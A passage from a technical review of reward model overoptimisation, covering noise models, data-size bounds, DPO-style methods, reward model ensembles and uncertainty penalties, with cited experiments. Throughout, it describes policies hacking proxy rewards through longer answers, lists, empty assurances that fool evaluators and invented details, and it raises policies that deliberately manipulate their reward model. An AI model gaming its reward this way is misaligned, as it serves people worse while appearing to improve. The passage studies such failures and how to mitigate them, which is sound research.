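Random errors alone need not make gold reward fall, as in the toy case where the proxy is gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If gold reward has variance σ², the noise has variance τ² and both average zero, the average gold reward among responses with proxy score x is:

x · σ² / (σ² + τ²)

This is the regression line for two normally distributed quantities. Its slope is the covariance of gold and proxy reward, σ², divided by the variance of the proxy, σ² + τ². More noise flattens the slope but can't make it negative. A response with a very high proxy score probably has both a large error and high quality. Gao and colleagues proved that the result also holds approximately for noise confined to a narrow band.

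Noise with rare, large values can make average gold reward fall as the number of samples grows, even if the noise is independent of quality. Suppose that gold reward follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy matches it exactly, except that the proxy adds 10 to one response in 1,000, chosen at random. A sample of 100 usually contains no such response, and best-of-100 has an average gold reward of 2.27. A sample of 3,000 contains about three, one of which nearly always wins because of its bonus, and the average falls to 0.89. With 10,000 samples, the average recovers to 1.5 because the winner is usually the best of about ten bonus responses.

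Gao and colleagues thought their curves fell mainly because optimised responses had moved outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to reward length, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after length had stopped helping. The team had seen policies produce very long answers where short ones would have been better.

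On this account, β reflects failures outside the training data, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy curve reflects ordinary noise. The account fits the finding that β shrank as reward models grew, but no experiment separated the two causes.

They also considered policies that deliberately manipulate the reward model, but judged their own models too weak to do so. They advise caution in extrapolating the curves because a policy that could manipulate the reward model might not follow them.

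### How much optimisation a dataset can support

The results on data size did not show how much further a developer can safely optimise if she doubles the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model.

They imagine a large universe of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of these responses suitable as answers. The dataset has M comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor which responses later prompts would make suitable. A policy that stays within an average of K nats of its starting point can then gain at most:

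σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this expression limits how selective the policy can be. Choosing the best of n responses requires a KL divergence of about log n nats, and the best of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

The other term comes from the limited information in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about responses that were not compared, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

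The KL budget should therefore grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data's value, and a larger one adds risk without raising the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means a tenfold increase in n. Because p is unknown for real datasets, the rule gives the rate at which to raise the budget as data accumulate, but not its initial size.

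The ceiling rises slowly with more data. With p at 1%, it is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times the data doesn't quite double it. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies whose gain grows at the same rate as the ceiling, so the bound's growth rate is tight. Their theorems cover clean labels and noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent, which means that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A real reward model generalises from the responses it has seen to similar ones, and p represents this only crudely. The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward declines, because its ceiling is flat beyond log(1 + 2pM), which allows actual gold reward either to level off or to fall.

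To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For every proxy, they ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward along the curve.

With clean labels, peak gold reward was linear in √(log M), with r² between 0.97 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √M or M fitted far worse (r² of 0.80 and 0.57, respectively). Noise that changed a third of the labels lowered r² for the √(log M) fit to about 0.95 or 0.96. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates ideal KL-penalised training gave almost the same results.

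The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than these figures suggest. Each fit used only ten reward models. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, growth proportional to log M fitted about as well as √(log M), though the square root fitted better for the larger proxies with clean labels. The fits also describe only the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurred, so the advice on setting a KL budget still rests on the theory. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human labels.

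### Training without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, none of which uses a separate reward model. These methods should avoid overoptimisation if it comes only from repeatedly querying a faulty reward model.

DPO, IPO and SLiC each use the policy as its own reward model. A response's implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient that controls how far the policy moves. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses. IPO penalises the squared distance between that difference and a fixed margin. SLiC penalises the policy only when the difference is smaller than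 the margin.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons and seven values of the coefficient. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward, measuring the share of 256 test prompts on which it preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. When the KL constraint was weak, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline, because it began before the policy had seen any comparison twice. DPO and SLiC produced the same pattern with another model and dataset.

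The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up much better. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline. These results are compatible with the weak effect of policy size in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because their reward model stayed the same, whereas in direct alignment a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape they used for best-of-n, fitted them about as well. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is too wide to tell such similar curves apart. The rise and fall in win rate is much better established than the formula.

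The decline has a different explanation here, which is that a finite set of comparisons doesn't determine a single best policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. DPO's loss depends only on A and B, and it is lowest when they are equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on C, which was never compared with anything, and splits the rest evenly between A and B. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

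The usual training statistics did not predict the fall in win rate. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no clear relationship with the win rate. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still fell and may have fallen further than it did without the penalty.

### Adding attribute ratings to the training data

A preference label records which response won but not why. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMORM, a method that adds some of this information during reward model training by putting two output heads on one language model. One head learns a single score from preference pairs in the usual way. The other is trained to minimise squared error when predicting separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

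Both heads take the same internal state as input, so training the model to predict the ratings also changes the input to the single-score head. After training, a developer can ignore the ratings head and use the model as an ordinary scalar reward model, with no extra compute.

Zhang and colleagues optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy against SMORM and against a baseline reward model trained only on preference pairs. They measured gold reward with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Unified-Feedback, a large preference collection. When the proxies were trained on a sample of Unified-Feedback, gold reward under the baseline rose slowly and then fell during PPO, while proxy reward kept rising. In a best-of-n test with 2-billion-parameter proxies, gold reward under the baseline fell as KL grew. Gold reward under SMORM rose throughout both tests.

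In a harder test, the proxies learned from a different preference collection, so the policy's prompts came from outside their training data. With 2-billion-parameter proxies, gold reward again kept rising under SMORM. Two earlier methods did well under only one kind of optimisation. With ODIN, which scores length separately, gold reward rose under best-of-n but fell under PPO. With GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, gold reward fell under best-of-n but rose under PPO. Testing either method with only one kind of optimisation could therefore have made it look robust.

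SMORM's single score did about as well alone as when averaged with the predicted ratings, but averaging two separately trained models did worse than the baseline in best-of-n sampling. The improvement therefore seems to come from training the heads together.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if preferences and ratings are positively correlated, a high single score guarantees a minimum average for the predicted ratings. The ratings are SMORM's own predictions, so a strange response that both heads overrate can satisfy this guarantee and still be bad.

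The best-of-n runs stopped at n = 405, or about 5 nats. In the invented case with β = 0.2, gold reward is also still rising at 5 nats and peaks at 6.25, so SMORM may have moved the peak beyond the end of the experiment without removing it. SMORM's advantage was less clear when Zhang and colleagues repeated the harder test with stronger proxies, built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The baseline showed no clear decline in that test either, although SMORM's lead over GRM was wider than with proxies trained on Unified-Feedback.

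## Combining several reward models

Two reward models can learn from the same comparisons and still fail on different responses. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five scalar models that differed only in their random seed, then ran best-of-n against each. Some were overoptimised and some were not, and the model with the highest validation loss was among those that were not. A developer with one reward model cannot easily tell whether it is prone to overoptimisation. With an ensemble, she scores every response with all five models and hopes that if one overrates a response, the others will not.

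### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues tested three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, rₖ into one reward:

Mean: R = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

Minimum: R = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ

Variance penalty: R = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

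| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.0 | 0.66 |
| Sound | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Bad, but overrated by all five | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Four of the five models overrate the hacked response, and the mean ranks it above the sound one. The minimum depends only on the fifth model's score, so it ranks the sound response higher. The variance penalty does the same when λ is above about 0.26. No rule helps with the bad response in the last row, because its five scores show no sign of a problem.

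Taking the minimum score guarantees that the ensemble overestimates a response only if every model does. But when no model is badly wrong, the minimum gives a noisier ranking than the mean. If the five models have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the error of their minimum 0.67.

The variance penalty treats a single very high score much like a single very low one. A response with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4 gets 0.88, which is lower than the sound response's score, even if the model that gave it a 4 was right. The best λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this dependence on scale.

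Both conservative rules need the models' scores to share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not set. If one model scores every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others, the minimum is nearly always that model's score, and the other four have almost no influence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) corrected this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The mean doesn't need this correction when it is only used to rank responses to the same prompt.

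### Five seeds and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' procedure with openly available models. Their gold evaluator was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold evaluator labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data the team flipped 25% of the labels. The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model and all their training data, including the flipped labels, and differed only in the initial weights of the output head and the order of the examples.

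The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The minimum and the variance penalty never led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles finished with about 30% more gold reward than the average single model when labels were clean, and about 75% more when they were noisy. The noisy runs are more informative because overoptimisation was hard to observe under best-of-n without label noise.

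PPO was a harder test, because without a KL penalty the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse. When the team extended the noisy-label runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the 0.01 penalty, gold reward under the ensembles stayed close to its best value.

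Disagreement among the ensemble members during PPO helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty (λ = 0.1). The policy trained on the mean was finding responses that some of the models scored far too highly.

Under best-of-n, the conservative rules' advantage over the mean looks smaller in win rates. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the final answers beat those chosen by single models 57.8% of the time under the mean, 58.3% under the minimum and 58.2% under the variance penalty. The mean's decline may therefore have come from much worse answers on a minority of prompts, which would barely change the win rate. Under PPO with the smallest proxies, the gap was also clear in win rates, which were 50.8% for the mean,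 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty.

Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. The gains from ensembling added to those from larger proxies and more data. Most reasonable values of λ worked.

The sample answers are less reassuring than the curves, because the ensemble removed repetition but not invented details. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter and more varied answer, but put Seattle–Tacoma airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. Best-of-12,500 with the variance penalty chose an answer with an invented journey time of 2 hours 28 minutes.

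### Human preferences and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues varied their reward models more deeply, starting at pretraining. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are faithful to the article. The reward models learned from human preferences for the first two tasks and from labels of logical consistency for the third.

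The 25 models were nearly interchangeable on held-out data, where their accuracies varied by about a percentage point, but their scores diverged once one of them was used to select responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 on average. Models from the same pretraining run scored the selected summaries 1.96 higher than the starting ones, and models from other pretraining runs scored them only 1.68 higher. Models with the same pretraining therefore share some of the errors that best-of-n selection exploits, so an ensemble of them is less varied than it looks.

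A larger reward model with 11 billion parameters served as the gold evaluator. It preferred the best-of-64 summaries to the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time when they were selected with a single 3-billion-parameter proxy, 87.3% with the mean of five proxies that had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with the mean of five that had different pretraining seeds. The rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, the minimum generally did worse, and conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller proxies on the Reddit task.

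Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. The table shows gold reward on the Reddit task when the reward models' scores are averaged, at KL penalties of 0.03 and 0.01. Where gold reward is lower at 0.01, loosening the penalty made the policy worse.

| Proxy size | Reward model | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Five fine-tuning seeds | −0.46 | −1.31 |
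| 220 million | Five pretraining seeds | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million | Five pretraining seeds | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | Single | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion | Five fine-tuning seeds | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion | Five pretraining seeds | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With the smallest proxies, every version overoptimised, though the ensemble whose members were pretrained differently lost the least. At 770 million parameters, only that ensemble was still improving. At 3 billion, no version declined, but the gold evaluator is open to doubt here because it was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data, to compare the responses. Ensembles still did better than single models in these comparisons, but the comparisons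 also showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL grew.

The team then looked for habits that had spread during training.

- On the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half of the responses were lists under three of the five models, and also under the ensemble.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post doubled too. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing like as long as these.
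- News summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article.

The members of all these ensembles had different pretraining seeds. The explanation in *Helping or Herding?* is that members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, where optimisation takes the policy. The paper plots the policy's habits only for ensembles that average their members' scores. A more conservative way of combining scores might have done somewhat better on lists, because two of the five models seem to have pushed the policy towards them less hard. It could not have done much about the shorter news summaries, which appeared under every member.

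### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues say that conservative ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimisation under best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it. The most likely reason for the difference is the source of the labels. When the labels come from a gold model, the proxy reward models can err only in copying it, and random label flips add no consistent bias. Models trained with different seeds respond differently to these scattered errors, so even five models with the same pretraining can correct each other. Human preference data also contain patterns that every model learns and over-applies, and changing the seed does not prevent this.

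The studies also measured different things. Coste and colleagues followed gold reward through a single training run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each penalty strength until it had roughly converged. A policy partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, so following one run can understate how exploitable a reward model is. Reading the responses also mattered, because the reward curves alone would not have shown the lists.

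The combination rule can't be the whole explanation, since Eisenstein and colleagues tried conservative rules and found little difference. Their experiment is closer to the situation of a developer who has human labels.

### How many models an ensemble is worth

Shared errors limit what averaging can do, and a standard formula from survey statistics says by how much. Suppose J models have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of their mean error is:

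σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

Independent models would give σ²/J, so the ensemble is worth this many independent models:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, five models count as 1.67. Ten count as 1.82, and no number of them can exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

Measured effective sizes are low. Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models from three families (two DeBERTa models, Gemma and Mistral) and estimated their effective size at about 1.5. Noise in their quality reference may have made that estimate too low, because such noise looks like error shared by the models. Panels of language models that judge fixed sets of examples show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had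 been independent.

Combining models from different families helps to some extent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product data for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any single judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained the errors they shared. Developers should therefore measure the correlation rather than infer it from the models' families. They should also measure it on responses from late in training, because optimisation may lead the policy to responses on which the models make the same errors.

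Afrin and Shihab connect effective size to best-of-n. Say that v is the variance of the ensemble's mean error and that best-of-n chooses among K responses. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then the winner's score overstates its quality, on average, by at most:

√(2v log K)

Error here excludes any constant amount by which the ensemble overrates every response to a prompt. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K responses, whose expected size grows no faster than √(log K). On average, the winner's quality falls short of the best available response's by at most twice the bound on that expected size.

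Because v is σ² divided by the effective size, the formula also gives the number of responses at which an ensemble reaches the same bound as a single model. Five models with an error correlation of 0.5 reach the single model's bound for K = 16 at 16 to the power 1.67, or about 100 responses. An unlimited number of such models would reach it at 256, and five independent models at about a million. On this measure, an ensemble with correlated errors allows only a modest increase in the number of responses. The bound applies to the gap between proxy and gold reward, which can widen without gold reward falling. It doesn't cover a policy that keeps adapting to the ensemble unless the errors continue to meet the bound's assumptions throughout.

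*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a related reason to expect averaging to help. It bounds the difference in expected reward between two optimised policies by the distance between their reward functions, measured on the starting model's responses. If averaging brings the proxy closer to the gold reward, more of the improvement in proxy reward carries over to the gold reward. Averaging can do this only to the extent that the members' errors cancel.

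### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared error

It would be convenient if the ensemble's own scores revealed how much error its members share. Afrin and Shihab prove that they cannot, and the proof takes two lines. As before, model j gives a response the score q + eⱼ, its true quality plus the model's error. Now take any quantity h that varies from response to response, and suppose instead that the true quality is q + h and each model's error is eⱼ − h. Every score is the same as before:

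(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

If all five reward models in an ensemble give a response a score of about 2, the response may be good and scored correctly, or it may have a true quality of −1 that all five overrate by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything calculated from them is the same too, including their variance, correlations and minimum. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs information from outside the ensemble, such as an answer key or a human judgement, or an assumption about the errors.

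Disagreement can even point the wrong way. Suppose each model's error is a shared part c plus a part of its own, uⱼ, all independent. For J models:

Variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The error that all the models share doesn't affect how much they disagree. Suppose five models have no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 1. Their average disagreement is 0.8, and the variance of their mean error is 0.2. Suppose another five have a shared error with a variance of 0.9 and individual errors with a variance of 0.1. Their average disagreement is only 0.08, but the variance of their mean error is 0.92, so a developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would get the one that is easier to exploit.

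This limits the variance penalty in particular. The penalty steers the policy away from responses that the models score differently and towards responses that they score similarly, including those that all of them overrate.

### Tests with newer models

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran a direct test on grade-school maths problems, where the gold reward is whether the answer is correct. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without a KL penalty. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was right. When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In a much longer run, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the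 correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training because the policy had learned stock phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly. Averaging log-probabilities is already fairly cautious, because it gives extra weight to a low dissenting score. If three evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth at 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 31%. Even with this rule, using four models from different companies didn't prevent the collapse. They didn't try taking the minimum score or adding a variance penalty.

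Giving the evaluator outside information helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the correct answers for 10% of the training prompts, and fell only slightly when it had them for 1%. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof, but it is one experiment on a task with short, checkable answers.

Afrin and Shihab compared combination rules on the same kind of problem, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 of the 120 test problems. The best single reward model picked a correct answer on 9 problems, the mean on 12, and the minimum and the variance penalty on 13 each. The test is too small to rank the combination rules, which differed by at most one problem. Compared with the average single model, using all five gave a small but statistically significant gain. The ensemble reduced overestimates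 of the chosen answer's quality more clearly than it improved the answers chosen.

### Cheaper versions

An ensemble of J models takes J times as long to train and to run. Giving each model a different pretraining seed takes far more compute because each seed needs its own pretraining run, although Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained T5 models.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the models' weights instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, average each weight across them, and use the result as a single reward model. This would normally ruin a neural network. It works here because fine-tuned models with the same pretraining tend to be linearly connected, meaning that a model partway along the straight line between two sets of weights still performs well. The method therefore depends on shared pretraining,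 and so gives up the kind of variety that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside one model. They copy each feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) into eight "experts". One expert is always active, with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, they merge the experts into one ordinary layer by a weighted average, tuning the weights of the seven on 1,000 preference pairs. They measured the costs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model:

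| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Experts, not merged | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Experts, merged | 2 hours | 382 ms |

Under PPO, gold reward with the merged model still peaked and then declined, but it stayed well above the level it collapsed to with a single model. The versions with four or six experts per token also generally had higher gold reward than WARM and ensembles of four seeds. The gold evaluator was trained on the same human preference data as the proxies. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model from OpenAI, provided a separate check. In its comparisons, the policy trained with the six-expert version beat the one trained on the ensemble's minimum by 28.3% to 11.5%, with the rest ties, but beat the one trained on the mean by only 22.0% to 17.6%. The four-expert version lost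 to the mean by 11.8% to 17.1%. As in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, conservative rules had no clear advantage when the labels came from people.

The merged model was also sensitive to the fixed weight. At a weight of 0.1, gold reward fell late in training while the proxy kept rising. At 0.75, gold reward peaked highest but then declined. A weight of 0.5 gave the best final policy.

Ensemble members can also share most of one network. Fu and Xue describe earlier work that puts several output heads on a common model. They also describe a comparison in which separate sets of small add-on weights (LoRA adapters) resisted reward hacking better than separate heads. Both designs produce several scores per response, so a developer can still take the minimum or penalise variance. A merged model produces only one score, so a developer who wants to penalise uncertainty has to estimate it from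 that single model.

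## Lowering the reward where the model is uncertain

Disagreement within an ensemble gives a rough measure of uncertainty, but the developer has to train and run several models to get it. Methods that need less compute make a small addition to a single reward model and estimate how well its training data cover a response.

A penalty for uncertainty should lower the reward only where more data might show that the score is wrong. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes from having too little data and shrinks as more is collected. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement among people and remains however many of them label a pair. If the data are sufficient to establish that people split evenly between two responses, the penalty should not apply.

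### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced a method called AdvPO. It uses the list of numbers, e, that a scalar reward model's last layer produces for a prompt and response. The output head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is φ·e, where φ is the list of weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining on huge amounts of text makes e dependable, while φ rests on the preference data alone. They therefore look for uncertainty in φ:

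U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data

The matrix M records how much data there is in each direction that e can take. The term λI (λ times the identity matrix) ensures that M has an inverse, and b scales the uncertainty.

Suppose e has only two numbers, one for how much a response explains and one for how much it relies on analogies. The preference data contain 1,000 responses at (1, 0) and 10 at (0, 1), and λ is 1. M then has 1,001 and 11 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.03b, and one at (0, 1) has 0.30b, because far fewer responses in the data rely on analogies.

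Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the true reward differs from the estimated reward by at most U plus a constant, with high probability. The constant covers errors in e, and AdvPO drops it because it is the same for every response. If e doesn't distinguish a true claim about salt from a false one, the problem won't show up in U. M also doesn't include the labels, so a thousand biased labels reduce U as much as a thousand good ones.

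The calculation takes little compute because M⁻¹ stays fixed during policy training. If e has 4,096 numbers, M has about 17 million entries, which is small compared with a model that has 7 billion parameters.

To check the estimate, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy of the same size, using a 13-billion-parameter gold evaluator. U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, especially on Reddit summaries, and using five models did not help. But the gap widens as training continues, so any quantity that grows during training will rise with it. The result therefore shows that U can warn of drift, but doesn't establish that it can identify individual responses with wrong scores.

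### Training against the least favourable weights

The simplest use of U is to subtract it from each response's reward. AdvPO instead considers every set of weights φ within a distance b of the estimate, with distance measured by M, and trains the policy against whichever set makes it look worst. It also compares the policy with reference responses, which can be good human-approved answers or the starting model's own. The objective has an exact solution for the worst weights, which leaves the policy to maximise:

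average reward − average reference reward − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g) − β × KL

Here g is the policy's average e minus the references' average e, so the penalty depends on the policy's average rather than on individual responses. Suppose the policy produces responses at (1, 2) and (1, −2) equally often. Each has an uncertainty of 0.60b, so penalising them separately gives an average penalty of 0.60b. Their average is (1, 0), and if the references also average (1, 0), AdvPO's penalty is zero. A zero penalty makes sense here because a mistaken weight on analogies would overrate one response and underrate the other by the same amount, leaving the average reward correct.

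In the test with a gold evaluator, Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and flipped 30% of the proxy's training labels. Gold reward under plain PPO rose and then fell on both datasets. Under AdvPO it stayed high, but the policy also stayed at a small KL divergence, so the curves don't show how AdvPO would perform at larger divergences.

They then trained on human preferences with a KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each pair of final responses in both orders. Three people decided the pairs where GPT-4 was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts.

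| AdvPO's opponent | Assistant: won–lost | Reddit: won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
| Variance penalty, three 3-billion models | 43%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
| Variance penalty, five LoRA adapters | 65.5%–19% | 84%–16% |
| U subtracted from each response's reward | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

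AdvPO beat every alternative, but much of its lead over PPO on Reddit posts seems to come from its reference responses. When PPO used them too, the lead shrank from 57 points to 16, which is within the margin of error of about 19. The ensemble baseline also used smaller reward models than AdvPO did.

The stopping rules also differed. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. That reward came from the proxy because the experiment had no gold evaluator, so the rule could easily select an overoptimised policy. For AdvPO, they chose a checkpoint where reward was high and uncertainty was not rising. A developer could apply this rule to ordinary PPO too, and the experiment doesn't show how much of AdvPO's advantage would then remain.

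### Ten heads on one frozen model

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) estimate uncertainty from ten output heads on one model. They first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model with a single head. They then added nine more heads and trained only the heads, which have 20,480 weights in total. The first stage took 51 hours and the second took 7. The resulting model takes up about 9 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten separate models.

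The ten heads differed substantially in their scores for the same responses and in the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, so more than a constant offset separated them. But all ten use the same frozen representation, so their disagreement, like AdvPO's uncertainty estimate, can capture uncertainty about the weights applied to that representation but not about the representation itself.

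The variance σ² of the ten scores enters the policy update through the KL penalty. For each response y, training maximises:

mean score − σ²(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

This is an ordinary KL penalty, except that its strength depends on each response's σ². The policy can move freely towards responses on which the heads agree but has to stay closer to its starting point on the others.

In the invented example below, three responses start out equally likely. The last two columns give their probabilities after ideal training, first with an ordinary KL coefficient of 1 and then with σ² as the coefficient.

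| Response | Mean score | σ² | Ordinary penalty | Variance-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, heads disagree | 2.0 | 4.0 | 57.4% | 17.5% |
| Slightly lower score, heads agree | 1.5 | 0.5 | 34.8% | 78.6% |
| Low score, heads agree | 0.0 | 0.5 | 7.8% | 3.9% |

(The variance-aware figures come from solving the objective directly. The solution that Banerjee and colleagues print multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of score over variance. It can't be exact, because adding a constant to every score would change its answer but not the objective's.)

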